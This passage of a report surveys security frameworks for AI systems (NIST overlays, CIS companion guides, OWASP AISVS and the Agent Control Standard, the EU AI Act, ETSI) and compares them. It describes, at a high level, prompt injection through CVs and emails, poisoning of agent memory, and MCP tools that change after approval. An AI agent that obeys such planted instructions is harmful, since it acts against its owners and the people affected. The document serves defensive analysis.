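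Recruitment software may not fit NIST's category of predictive AI. Some products use a language model to read CVs, so David C's example of an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV applies to them. NIST says organisations can use several overlays together, so this company should combine the overlays for predictive and generative AI. That is sensible, provided the company knows what kind of model its supplier uses.

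### What NIST has to assume

NIST made the overlay for moderate-impact systems, a choice it could not have derived from an attack taxonomy. It assumes that the organisation has rated its AI system as moderate-impact and implemented the matching baseline. NIST treats this assumption as provisional, and asked reviewers to suggest other ways of deciding which controls an organisation already has.

Systems with the same use can have very different impacts. A biscuit factory loses an afternoon's production if its model misses a failing conveyor belt. An airline whose model misses a failing engine part could lose an aircraft, and FIPS 199 would rate that threat to life as high impact. Attackers could poison both models with the same techniques, so a list of attacks is not enough to determine which organisation needs stronger controls.

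The assumption is riskier for an organisation that falls short of the moderate baseline. NIST includes only the controls that address risks specific to predictive AI, so an organisation that used the overlay as a complete checklist would miss ordinary protections that NIST assumed were already in place. NIST may also include an enhancement without the control it builds on. For instance, an organisation could set up tests for stolen model data under SC-07(10) without the basic network boundary protection of SC-07.

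NIST also assumes that an organisation using the overlay has a working security programme, with policies, a process for managing risk, and controls on its other systems. Most federal agencies and large companies have one, and repeating all of it for every AI system would be wasteful. Smaller organisations are the least likely to have such a programme, but participants at a workshop in January 2026 told NIST that these organisations would especially benefit from practical resources.

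NIST also chose the uses with help from commenters. An earlier concept paper had four scenarios for predictive AI, which NIST merged into two. If NIST had chosen fraud detection or medical diagnosis instead, the same taxonomy of attacks would have led to different tailoring. For example, a bank that blocks suspicious payments would care much more than a recruiter about how quickly a control works.

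### What the organisation still has to decide

NIST offers the overlays as a voluntary starting point, and organisations can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. An organisation that uses them still has to make several of the decisions that determine how much protection it gets.

Some of these are thresholds. Under SA-15(01), NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model unless it meets their quality metrics, which can include resilience to known attacks. The organisation chooses the metrics and the passing score, so it could set a score that its model has already reached. Under SI-04(02), automated tools should detect attempts to poison the model, evade it or extract information from it, and alert the right people. The organisation decides how severe an alert must be before it reaches them.

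The outline helps most with exposure and harm, two of the five premises needed to get from a vulnerability to a control, because it describes two uses and assumes an impact level. It is much weaker on effectiveness, because the sample entries contain no test results or estimates of how often a control stops an attack. The entries also have no field for cost or for who should implement the control. Without that second field, when a supplier runs the model, the supplier and its customer could each expect the other to set up separate accounts for training and scoring.

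Part of the vagueness is deliberate, because an overlay that named exact intervals and thresholds would be wrong for many of its users. In discussing NIST's related guidance, participants at the January workshop asked for help with implementation but warned that overly specific content would soon be out of date. NIST could better address both concerns by giving worked examples with real numbers and labelling them as examples. A recruiter could then see that a particular company scans after every retraining and at least once a month, and decide whether that schedule made sense for its own system.

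### Five planned uses and a late timetable

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists five uses for which the agency plans overlays. COSAiS was the project's original name, short for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. The five are:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents that work together
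- developing AI models, for which NIST would map SP 800-53 to its existing guidance for developers

On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that a presidential order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they previously wrote "Artificial Intelligence". The new name reflects that order rather than a shift to systems more intelligent than people. The five planned uses are unchanged, and older documents keep their old titles.

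NIST planned to publish the overlays in a series of reports. NISTIR 8605 would explain the method, and 8605A would contain the overlay for predictive AI. Generative AI, developers and agents would follow in 8605B, 8605C and 8605D, with both kinds of agent system in the last volume. The schedule has slipped:

| Publication | Plan | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| First draft overlay | Early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025 | Outline only, January 2026 |
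| Drafts of NISTIR 8605 and 8605A | By the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June 2026) | Neither listed on the project page on 2 December 2026 |
| Drafts of 8605B, 8605C and 8605D | During 2026 and 2027 | None listed on 2 December 2026 |
| Final versions of the whole series | 2027, if resources allow | Not yet due |

The drafts of 8605 and 8605A were at least five months late. The January outline was still available for download on the project page, which listed no new date.

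The order of publication is awkward for the owner of assistant B, the invented email assistant that can send messages, because B is an agent and its owner has to wait for the last volume. Starting with predictive AI makes some sense, since it is older and better understood and NIST can test its method there first. But an agent with access to a mailbox can do more damage than most models that only score or predict, and companies already use such agents. For now, B's owner can apply AC-06 directly. The discussion in the January outline helps a little because it explicitly counts AI agents among the identities that need restricted access.

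NIST is revising the taxonomy from which the overlays start. On 9 November 2026 it published a draft of a new edition (NIST, 2026), which focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. Comments were due by 18 December. The agent overlay should benefit from having a fuller list of attacks to map. However, the January outline cites attack numbers from the 2025 edition, so NIST and any organisation that has built its own mapping from the outline will have to check those links against the new edition.

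### A profile of outcomes

NIST is also writing a broader document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), and published a preliminary draft in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes for any organisation, to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attackers who use AI. The overlays cover only the first area.

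An *outcome* is a result that an organisation should achieve by any means it chooses. One outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework is that the organisation defines, enforces and reviews people's access permissions and follows the principle of least privilege. A board can use this to check whether anyone is controlling access. The engineer who sets up the recruitment software needs more detail, such as whether the training program should have its own account. The AC-06 entry in the overlay covers this.

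The difference is one of degree, since the main statement of AC-06 is hardly more specific than the outcome, and both leave the organisation to decide which permissions are necessary. SP 800-53 is more practical mainly because it adds enhancements, values for the organisation to fill in and, in a companion document, procedures for assessing each control. Megas and colleagues present the two projects as complementary, with the profile helping organisations prioritise outcomes and the overlays offering guidance on implementation.

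Kaitlin Betancourt, a lawyer at Goodwin Procter, similarly described the profile in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) as a set of recommended considerations rather than specific requirements. A legal analysis on Mondaq, *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, suggested that regulators and plaintiffs might still come to use it as a benchmark for whether a company had taken reasonable care.

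NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and its workshop, and planned to publish a fuller draft in 2026. On 14 November the project page, by then retitled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

Some commenters objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the team had used wherever AI seemed to make no difference. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public session in April, gives encryption as an example, since encrypting a stored model is no different from encrypting other stored data. The commenters said that organisations disagree about which practices are standard, and that the phrase could hide real differences between AI and other software. NIST proposed to write instead that it had identified no AI-specific considerations. This avoids the argument over what counts as standard, but under NIST's preferred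 definition it would still mean that an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient for AI systems, which may not be true if the programme is weak.

NIST proposed a bigger change, which was to remove the profile's priorities altogether. The preliminary draft rated each outcome 1, 2 or 3, for high, moderate or "foundational" priority, with "foundational" as the lowest level. Commenters found the scheme unclear. NIST also considered clarifying the three levels, adding a fourth for work that should come first, or replacing them with a scale of how much AI changes ordinary practice, but it preferred to remove them.

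NIST argued that priorities differ between organisations such as a hospital and a shop, and that any it assigned could conflict with those in its industry profiles or quickly go out of date. It also worried that a security team might fail to get a budget for something its organisation badly needed because NIST had given it a priority of 3.

These are good reasons to doubt a single ranking for every organisation, but weaker reasons to drop the scale of how much AI changes ordinary practice. That scale would vary much less between a hospital and a shop, and it would show a team with an existing security programme where to look first. Without any such guide, a small company has to put more than 100 outcomes in order itself.

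## How the CIS Controls rank safeguards for AI systems

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) tells small companies where to start. Its CIS Controls began as a grassroots effort to identify the most common and important attacks and turn that knowledge into actions for defenders, according to CSF Tools' *Critical Security Controls v8.1* (2025). CIS (2024) released version 8.1 in June 2024, adding new asset classes and a governance function. The list groups 153 safeguards under 18 headings, which CIS calls "Controls". For example, requiring a second login factor for remote access is a safeguard under the heading of access control management.

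### Three Implementation Groups

CIS sorts the safeguards into three Implementation Groups by how difficult and costly they are to put in place. Each group includes everything in the one before it.

| Group | Safeguards added | Running total | Typical organisation | An added safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG1 | 56 | 56 | Small or medium-sized, with little IT or security expertise | Keep an inventory of computers and other devices (1.1) |
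| IG2 | 74 | 130 | Has staff who manage IT, and departments with different risks | Allow only approved software to run (2.5) |
| IG3 | 23 | 153 | Employs security specialists and holds sensitive or regulated data | Grant access according to people's roles (6.8) |

Every organisation starts with IG1, which CIS calls "essential cyber hygiene". According to CIS's *Guide to Implementation Groups (IG)* (2024), how far it should go after that depends on its size and complexity, the types of data it holds, its resources, the threats it faces and its risk. These factors can conflict. A two-person accountancy firm has the resources of an IG1 organisation but holds client data that would suit IG3. It should still begin with the 56 safeguards in IG1, but it may need to pay someone else to install some of the rest.

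CIS's groups depend mainly on the organisation, while NIST's baselines depend on how much harm the failure of one system could do. CIS's criterion is easier to judge but gives less information about any one system.

### The Community Defense Model

A safeguard can be cheap and easy without being much use, so CIS also checks its groups against data on attacks. It calls the method the Community Defense Model. It published a first edition in 2020 and a second in September 2021. The method has four steps:

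1. Choose the most important types of attack from incident data. CIS used Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report and other sources, and chose malware, ransomware, web application hacking, misuse by insiders, and targeted intrusions.
2. For each type, list the ATT&CK techniques that attackers use to carry it out.
3. Link each technique to the safeguards that help against it.
4. Calculate the share of the techniques that have at least one safeguard from a given group.

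For example, if the ransomware list had 50 techniques and IG1 included a safeguard against 39 of them, IG1 would score 78%. CIS reports this score for ransomware, but the technique counts here are hypothetical.

| Set of techniques | IG1 (56 safeguards) | All 153 safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 78% | 92% |
| All five attack types together | 77% | 91% |
| Everything in ATT&CK | 74% | 86% |

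For the other four attack types, CIS (2021) gives IG1 scores of 77% for malware, 83% for targeted intrusions, and 86% for both web application hacking and insider misuse. Some techniques have no safeguard, and Tripwire, a security company, points out that ATT&CK has no mitigation for some of those techniques either.

The shares that CIS says IG1 "defends against" are shares of techniques, not of attacks. The model measures coverage rather than effectiveness, and CIS credits a safeguard if it can either mitigate or detect a technique.

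If an intruder has to get through five steps and a company has safeguards against four of them, its score is 80%. The company will stop about 76% of these attacks if each safeguard independently stops 30% of attempts, but only about 19% if each one stops 5%.

The scores also understate the value of the later groups, because a second safeguard against the same technique adds nothing to a coverage score. The 97 safeguards in IG2 and IG3 add only 14 percentage points against the five attack types, or about a tenth as much per safeguard as IG1, but a bank would be making a mistake if it stopped at IG1 because of these figures.

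IG1 scores 86% against web application hacking, its joint highest score, even though it includes none of the 14 safeguards that CIS lists under "Application Software Security". This is probably because ATT&CK mostly describes what intruders do to a network, and counts breaking in through a public-facing application as a single technique, whatever the flaw. IG1 includes updating bought software, which helps against that technique. But updates to bought software don't help when a company's own developers wrote the flaw, and many companies now build their own AI assistants.

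### What the attack data decided

CIS sorted the safeguards into the three groups by cost and difficulty, not by attack data. The model later showed that the cheap ones covered many attack techniques. Curtis Dukes, who heads CIS's work on best practices, more or less said so when he told Tripwire that the choices had come from the community and that CIS could now cite data for them.

This result is still useful, because the cheap safeguards could have covered few ATT&CK techniques. It would be more useful alongside the coverage of 56 safeguards picked at random from the 153. If those also covered about 70% of the techniques, the result would mostly show that techniques are easy to link to safeguards. CIS's announcement doesn't give that figure.

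CIS also calls Safeguard 4.1, a process for configuring systems securely, the "linchpin" because it helps against more of the techniques than any other safeguard. A broad safeguard will tend to have the highest count, since almost any attack is harder on a well-configured computer. Setting up this process early is sensible, but the count doesn't show that it prevents more losses than tested backups, for example. In the same announcement, CIS recommends its own Benchmarks, a set of configuration guides.

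The second edition uses version 8.2 of ATT&CK, as Jarose notes in *Cyber-Attack Defense*, and the 2020 edition of Verizon's report, so its data are older than nearly all the AI products that companies now run. A third edition is due. CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), the page for a June webinar, promises an analysis of when in an attack each safeguard would stop the intruder. The page describes better coverage and updated frameworks but doesn't mention AI, and on 1 November it still gave the release date only as 2026.

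### Three companion guides for AI

For AI, CIS has instead published advice on how to apply the existing list. On 20 April 2026, CIS (2026) released three companion guides written with the security vendors Astrix Security and Cequence Security. One covers language models, one covers agents, and the third covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI systems connect to outside tools, data and services.

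CIS split the guidance because each layer has its own weak points. A company with a chatbot that only answers questions mainly needs the first guide, while the owner of assistant B, the invented email assistant that can send messages, needs at least two. Each guide explains how the safeguards under all 18 headings apply, so a company that needs all three has 54 sets of advice to read, which is a lot for an organisation with no security staff.

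**Language models.** Safeguard 4.1 normally concerns settings such as which network connections a computer accepts. In *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, Jonathan Sander (2026), a chief technology officer at Astrix, explains that the guides extend this idea to AI because system prompts "are configuration, not content". A system prompt is the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Suppose an employee rewrites a support chatbot's prompt to make it friendlier and accidentally deletes the line about not discussing other customers' orders. Nobody may notice if the company treats the prompt as ordinary text, whereas treating it as configuration means that someone reviews the change and can restore the old version.

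Reviewing changes to the prompt takes little effort and protects against careless edits by the company's own staff, but an outsider's hidden instruction can still override a reviewed prompt. The chatbot can also change without any edit by the company when its supplier updates the model. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) includes these updates among the risks that the ordinary safeguards were not written for.

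**Agents.** Safeguard 2.5, under which a company lists the programs that may run and blocks all others, is the closest ordinary safeguard to CIS's main advice on agents. CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* applies the same idea to an agent's tools. This list has to be more detailed, because one email tool might read, draft, send and delete messages. B's owner could allow reading and drafting, require approval for sending, and leave deleting off the list.

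CIS also calls for checking identity and permissions every time an agent calls a tool, and for a person to approve "high‑impact actions". The owner has to decide which actions those are. Changing a supplier's bank details certainly is one, sending an internal meeting reminder probably isn't, and replying to a customer could be either.

Safeguard 2.1 requires a company to keep an inventory of its software, which works well when programs change only if someone installs an update. But a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools to an AI system, can change what it offers at any time. A company could approve a server in March because it only looks up invoices, then find in May that it also issues refunds. CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol* therefore asks companies to record what each server can do, watch for changes and block new capabilities until someone approves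 them.

That would catch the refund tool. It might not catch a tool that keeps its name and description but starts sending copies of the invoices elsewhere. CIS also asks for signed software and for checks on where it came from, which helps if the company runs the server itself. If a supplier runs it, the company may never see the code.

### Where the ordinary safeguards run out

CIS thinks much of its list applies directly to AI, including its advice on inventories, configuration, logins, logging, software flaws and suppliers. Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* compares the list with a set of agent-governance tools that Microsoft publishes. It counts 42 of the 153 safeguards as relevant to agent infrastructure, and interprets the device inventory in Safeguard 1.1 as a search for unregistered agents. Microsoft says its tools fully address 28 of the 42, partly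 address ten and leave four gaps. A company shouldn't rely on a supplier's assessment of its own product, and Microsoft tells users to make their own assessments with qualified auditors.

CIS says that for some risks, reinterpreting a safeguard isn't enough and companies need explicit additional controls. For language models, these include separating trusted from untrusted text, recording where models and datasets came from, and being able to contain an AI system that behaves unexpectedly.

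CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) is also meant to show where agents need "new patterns", and the clearest case is an agent's memory. Ordinary data protection mostly limits who can read a file, but an agent acts on what it remembers, so limiting who can write to its memory matters just as much. In the ATLAS case study on ChatGPT, researchers used hidden instructions to alter the stored memories, which affected later conversations. CIS asks companies to restrict access to memory, set rules for deleting it, clean what goes in and validate the contents before the agent uses them.

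Restricting access and deleting old entries are ordinary engineering. Cleaning and validation are much harder, and a company could mark both as complete after installing a weak filter.

CIS has a better answer for actions than for text. It says that a request from a model "is not an authorization decision". Ordinary software outside the model, such as the MCP server, has to check who is making the request and whether the rules allow the action. If an injected email causes B to try to forward a contract, the server will refuse, no matter how many times B repeats the request.

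Sander goes further and argues that prompt injection, agents misusing their privileges when outsiders trick them, and tools changing after approval are structurally the same failure. In each, he says, a system without fixed authorisation rules trusts something it shouldn't and takes an action it shouldn't. His account fits B well but not David C's recruitment software, which has permission to write scores, so a false score would pass every authorisation check.

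Customers are also limited in which safeguards they can apply themselves. CIS distinguishes between agents that run on a provider's systems, on the company's own systems and on a local device, because where an agent runs determines who controls its memory, logs and tools. A company that rents its agent may have to ask the supplier for half of these safeguards, and it is better to ask before signing the contract.

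### An order based on judgement

CIS promises "prioritized" recommendations, and Sander says that the Implementation Groups apply throughout the guides. For AI, this ranking rests on judgement. CIS credits the three organisations' "collective expertise" and cites no data on AI attacks. Its only published percentages concern ordinary networks, so it would be wrong to tell a board that IG1 addresses 77% of attacks on the company's AI agent, or even 77% of the techniques used in them.

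CIS could try to repeat its calculation for AI, with ATLAS in place of ATT&CK. The first step, selecting five common attack types, might leave out prompt injection, which ranked low in OWASP's incident data. The third step would depend on ATLAS's links between techniques and mitigations, which are often thin. For now, expert judgement is a reasonable basis for ranking the AI safeguards, provided that CIS makes clear that the evidence for the older list doesn't cover the new advice.

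The experts also have products to sell. Astrix is the principal author of the guides on language models and agents, according to Sander, and contributed to the one on MCP. It sells security for the keys, tokens and accounts that software uses to log in, and the guides give these a lot of attention. Cequence sells a gateway that sits between agents and the tools they use. Three days after the release, its head of marketing described the gateway as the "enforcement layer" for the MCP guide. Dasher (2026), in *CIS MCP Security Guide*, matches each of the MCP guide's main recommendations to a feature of the gateway.

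This bias doesn't make the advice wrong. David C, who works for the British government and has no gateway to sell, also wants to restrict what a fooled model can do, and so does OWASP. Vendors that protect agents have probably seen failures that a standards body hasn't. The bias is more likely to affect what the guides emphasise. For example, a company whose agent rarely needs to send email could disconnect that tool for free, but no vendor earns money from that.

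On 27 July, CIS (2026) followed the guides with a separate spreadsheet, version 8.1.2, for putting them into practice. A team can use it to assign safeguards to owners and track progress across models, agents and MCP components. This helps the team decide who should install each control, but it doesn't add evidence for the order of the safeguards.

### One order for very different systems

Sander advises starting with the first two headings, the inventories of devices and software, and listing every model, agent and MCP server together with the credentials that connect them. An inventory doesn't stop attacks by itself, but it is the right place to start in a large company where employees have connected dozens of agents without telling anyone, because nobody can restrict an agent they don't know about. A firm that has only assistant B can finish the inventory in ten minutes and should then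 go straight to B's permissions.

The ordinary groups could slow that firm down. Safeguard 2.5, the list of approved software, belongs to IG2, and role-based access belongs to IG3, because both take a lot of work on a network with thousands of programs and users, but removing one tool from one agent takes a minute. A small firm that applied these groups to its AI systems would finish 56 other safeguards, including staff training and data disposal rules, before it restricted the tool that could cost it $200,000 a year. That order would do no harm if the firm ran assistant A, which can't send anything.

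CIS can't know which assistant a firm has, so some mismatch is unavoidable in a list that thousands of organisations share. But many of them would choose worse safeguards without it. A ten-person firm could estimate its own attack rates and losses, but it would mostly be guessing, and a consultant might charge more to improve the estimates than the safeguards cost. More likely, the firm would do no analysis and buy whatever a salesperson recommended. Compared with that, starting with IG1 is a good plan, and most of it protects the computers and accounts that the AI system depends on.

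The firm should make one exception to CIS's order. If an AI system can send messages, move money, run code or change records, someone should review what it can do before working through the rest of the list. This review requires no attack statistics and very little expertise, and for B it would lead to the approval step that saves far more than it costs.

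## Requirements that can be tested and laws that make them binding

A firm that follows CIS's advice on agents will eventually have to show a customer, an auditor or its own board that it has done so. An assessor needs a statement that could be tested and found false. "We manage our agents' credentials" is too vague for that, because it could be written by a firm that changes its keys every week or by one that wrote a key policy in 2024 and forgot about it.

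OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* collects such statements. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, on topics from training data to monitoring. OWASP modelled it on the ASVS, its standard for web applications, and wants every requirement to be "verifiable, testable, and implementable".

### From a control to a pass or a fail

OWASP's requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Rotating a credential means replacing it so that the old one stops working. The requirement is more specific than "manage agent credentials", which could cover many different actions, because it identifies the kind of credential and says it must be replaced on a defined schedule, which a tester can compare with what actually happens.

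An assessor of assistant B, the invented email assistant, would ask the firm for its key-change schedule and check when B's mailbox key last changed. B fails if the schedule is every 30 days and the key is 70 days old, or if there is no schedule. Two assessors with the same records should reach the same answer.

Rotation limits how long a stolen key is useful. If a thief steals a key only once and is equally likely to do so on any day, a key that changes every *T* days will work for another *T*/2 days on average, or 15 days under B's schedule. But a firm that rotates its keys every ten years also has a defined schedule, so it would pass, even though a stolen key would work for another five years on average. OWASP leaves the interval to the firm, much as NIST leaves blanks in its controls, so C9.4.3 tests whether a firm keeps to its schedule, not whether the schedule is adequate. Rotation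 also does nothing against a planted instruction, because B uses its own valid key when it is fooled.

For each requirement, OWASP's accompanying wiki describes the attacks it defends against, the evidence an assessor should collect and the known gaps, such as immature tools. The wiki therefore adds instructions that a mapping of requirements to attacks would lack, and assessors may find it more useful than the requirements themselves.

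The version number in "v1.0-C9.4.3" matters because OWASP warns that requirement numbers may change between versions, and that a number without a version refers to the latest text. A supplier that signs a contract citing only "C9.4.3" could therefore be committed to a different requirement two years later. The standard has already changed a lot. The programme of a June 2026 conference, published by OWASP (2026), still described the standard as having more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters, over twice as many requirements as version 1.0 contains.

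### Where "testable" is strained

Robustness against determined attackers is much harder to express as a testable requirement. Requirement 11.2.4 in a pre-release draft of the chapter *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* called for tests with *adaptive attacks*, which a tester designs to defeat the particular defences in use. The tests had to confirm "no measurable robustness loss across releases". The final wording may differ, but anyone writing such a requirement would face the same difficulties.

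Adaptive attacks are the right kind of test, since a developer can train a system to resist any fixed list of attacks. But the result depends on the tester's skill and time. A specialist with a month may break a system that a junior consultant passed after a day, even though both followed the requirement.

The phrase "no measurable robustness loss" causes a second problem by giving a developer who wants to pass a reason to test less, since a small test can miss a real loss. If 5% of attacks succeed against the old release and 8% against the new one, a tester who tries 100 attacks on each would expect about five and eight successes, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 2,000 attacks on each, the expected numbers are 100 and 160, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Comparing a release with the previous one also lets bad systems pass. If 60% of attacks succeeded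 last year and 60% succeed now, the system meets the requirement.

Requirement 11.3.3 in the same draft covered membership inference attacks, which reveal whether someone's record was in the training data. It required that the accuracy of simulated attacks "does not meaningfully exceed random guessing". If a clinic tested its model with 10,000 patient records, half of them from the training data, an attack might identify 200 of the training records with certainty and guess at random on the other 9,800. It would be right about 5,100 times, an accuracy of 51%. Many assessors would accept that result, even though the attack had exposed 200 patients.

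The word "meaningfully" is hard to reconcile with the draft's preface, where OWASP said that conformance could be "objectively validated" and that it had excluded subjective guidance. OWASP could remove the subjectivity by adding numbers. For example, an independent tester who knows the defences might get 40 hours and 500 attempts, of which no more than five may succeed. Any system would clearly pass or fail that test. But a 1% success rate would cost assistant B $40,000 a year at 100 hostile messages, and would hardly matter for assistant A, which can't send anything. Meeting a threshold strict enough for B would waste money on A.

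A system's design sometimes determines whether a requirement can be tested. The draft asked for a second model, fixed rules or the agent's own structured review to check high-risk actions before the agent takes them. It also asked assessors to verify that an attacker cannot override the check through prompt injection. If the check is a rule that compares the recipient with a list of approved addresses, an assessor can read the code and be fairly confident. If the check is another language model that reads the same email as the agent, nobody knows how to verify that an attacker cannot override it.

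Version 1.0 includes some requirements for agents that are easy to test and others that are harder. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, lists several from the chapter on the Model Context Protocol, including approved lists of servers, a check of the access token on every request, and screening of tools' responses for hidden instructions. An assessor can test the first two by connecting an unapproved server and sending an expired token. For the third, an assessor can easily confirm that a filter exists, but finding out how much it misses is much harder. Beard works for LRQA, which sells AI penetration tests and so gains if customers want proof. He concludes that "AI security is becoming measurable". That is true of conformance, at least for the easier requirements, but a system that meets 180 of the 191 requirements could still fail the one that matters most for that system.

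### Choosing a level

OWASP gives each requirement one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing systems and systems that process personal data. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI and other systems that skilled attackers are likely to target. OWASP recommends aiming for at least Level 2 in most production systems.

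Organisations are supposed to choose a level according to their system's risk. OWASP states that the AISVS does not define a method for assessing that risk, so organisations must judge it themselves. The level descriptions help but are broad. Assistants A and B both belong at Level 2 because they read personal email in daily use, though B's expected loss is 200 times as large as A's. B's owner could reasonably apply a few Level 3 requirements to the sending function and leave out the rest.

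The choice of level can also determine whether anyone runs the difficult tests. Both robustness requirements discussed above were at Level 3 in the draft, so a firm that picked Level 2 would not have had to run an adaptive attack.

### Rules that software enforces

An agent may act thousands of times a day, far more often than an occasional assessment can check. The Agent Control Standard (ACS), which the OWASP GenAI Security Project took over in September 2026, aims to have software apply a firm's rules to each action. According to Forkast, the security vendor Zenity originally developed it. Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification has the same initials and much the same purpose, so buyers should check which one a product supports.

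The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a standard for how agent platforms expose "middleware hooks" and how policies can work through them. A *hook* is a point at which the platform passes information about the agent's next step to other software. For example, when a firm's agent is about to send an email, a hook could pass the recipient's address to a program that holds the firm's rules. The program might allow the email if the recipient is an existing customer and otherwise require a person's approval. The rules are separate from the agent, so the firm could keep them if it moved to another platform.

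Version 0.1.0 came out on 27 May 2026, according to Pillar Security, a vendor involved in the work. NHI Mgmt Group describes three parts:

- hooks at events such as the start of a session, a tool call, a change to the agent's memory or the creation of a further agent
- records of those events in formats that existing monitoring tools can read
- an inventory of the agent's models, tools, memory and sources of knowledge, updated as they change

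Pillar Security adds that the inventory and several other layers are optional, which makes the standard easier to adopt but means that "supports ACS" could describe quite different products.

Blocking actions seems to be less developed than monitoring them. A roadmap in a July 2026 copy of the Agent Control Standard's code scheduled "deny and modify" operations for the third planned version, both for the Model Context Protocol and for a related protocol for communication between agents. The roadmap may have changed since. Until a platform can refuse an action at the hook, the firm will have a good record of the forged invoice request but won't be able to stop it.

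The ACS would make some requirements easier to test, because an assessor could attempt a forbidden action and see whether the platform refuses it. The firm still has to set the rules itself, such as requiring approval for new recipients, and the rules apply only to actions that pass through a hook. A platform with one unhooked tool would have the same weakness as Claude Code Action, whose file-reading tool ran outside the isolated environment.

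### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

OWASP can't enforce the AISVS, so a firm could fail every requirement in it and keep running its system. The European Union's AI Act is legally binding and sets duties for *high-risk* systems, a category concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The category includes software that screens job applicants but probably not Assistant B, regardless of how much money Assistant B could lose.

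Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names the attacks and weaknesses that providers have to consider:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-trained components
- adversarial examples, or inputs designed to make a model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data
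- flaws in the model

Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks. The Act does not list the measures, so in this respect Article 15(5) is a descriptive framework, though it imposes a legal duty.

The detail is supposed to come from a *harmonised standard*, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. The law presumes that a provider who follows one meets the requirements it covers. The draft standard for this part of the Act is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282. Under it, the provider examines the system's circumstances, its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks, and decides which risks are acceptable. The provider selects measures only after this, then tests them and documents the result. In these steps, the provider has to supply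 most of the facts and judgements needed to get from a list of attacks to a choice of controls.

The draft has separate subsections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five named problems, where "controlling" means only limiting an attack's consequences. This division avoids relying on three filters that all fail in the same way. Threats specific to generative AI, however, get a single undivided subsection, the shortest part of the chapter on measures. The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, but its structure follows the Act, and Article 15(5) doesn't mention prompt injection by name. The generative AI subsection may be the most important one for a recruiter whose software reads CVs with a language model.

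CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and the draft has a subsection on acceptance criteria for tests. The draft also allows a provider to use an alternative where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided the technical documentation justifies it. Many defences are so immature that a standard without this option would be unworkable. But an assessor then has to judge a written justification, which takes much more judgement than comparing the age of a key with a schedule.

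None of this binds anyone yet. CEN's catalogue entry (2026) lists the draft as "Not Harmonized" and shows that it went out for comment on 7 May 2026. The German standards body took comments until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The delay is useful if the standard is finished before the duties apply. Otherwise, providers will have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means.

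### ETSI's "shall" and "should"

Europe has one finished standard for AI security, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223. The standards body ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. It has 72 provisions under 13 principles. Forty-nine of the provisions use "shall", which marks something an organisation must do to conform, and the other 23 are recommendations that use "should". Conforming is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it.

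Some of the 49 requirements are as easy to check as whether a key has been rotated. For example, developers who share model components with others must publish cryptographic hashes of those components, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. A customer can compute the hash of the file it received and compare it with the published one.

Other requirements are close to impossible to meet as written. One says that developers and operators "shall ensure" that systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks. No system built on a language model could literally do this, because nobody has a dependable fix for prompt injection. ETSI clearly doesn't mean it literally, since it also warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. An assessor would presumably ask whether the organisation had made a reasonable effort, and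 reasonable assessors will disagree about what that requires. ETSI has a separate document on assessing conformance, which may reduce the disagreement.

A requirement worded with "shall" can also leave open which controls to apply. Operators must apply controls to the risks they have identified, based on considerations that include cost and the organisation's tolerance for risk. A firm that tolerates a lot of risk could conform with very few controls.

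The division between requirements and recommendations is odd in places. ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches. A firm could therefore meet the requirement by keeping logs that nobody reads. ETSI also requires testing before deployment, but only recommends using independent testers. It may have wanted to spare small organisations the expense, which is a fair reason, but a firm that tests its own system will be much easier to satisfy than an independent tester.

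### Security terms for Pentagon contractors

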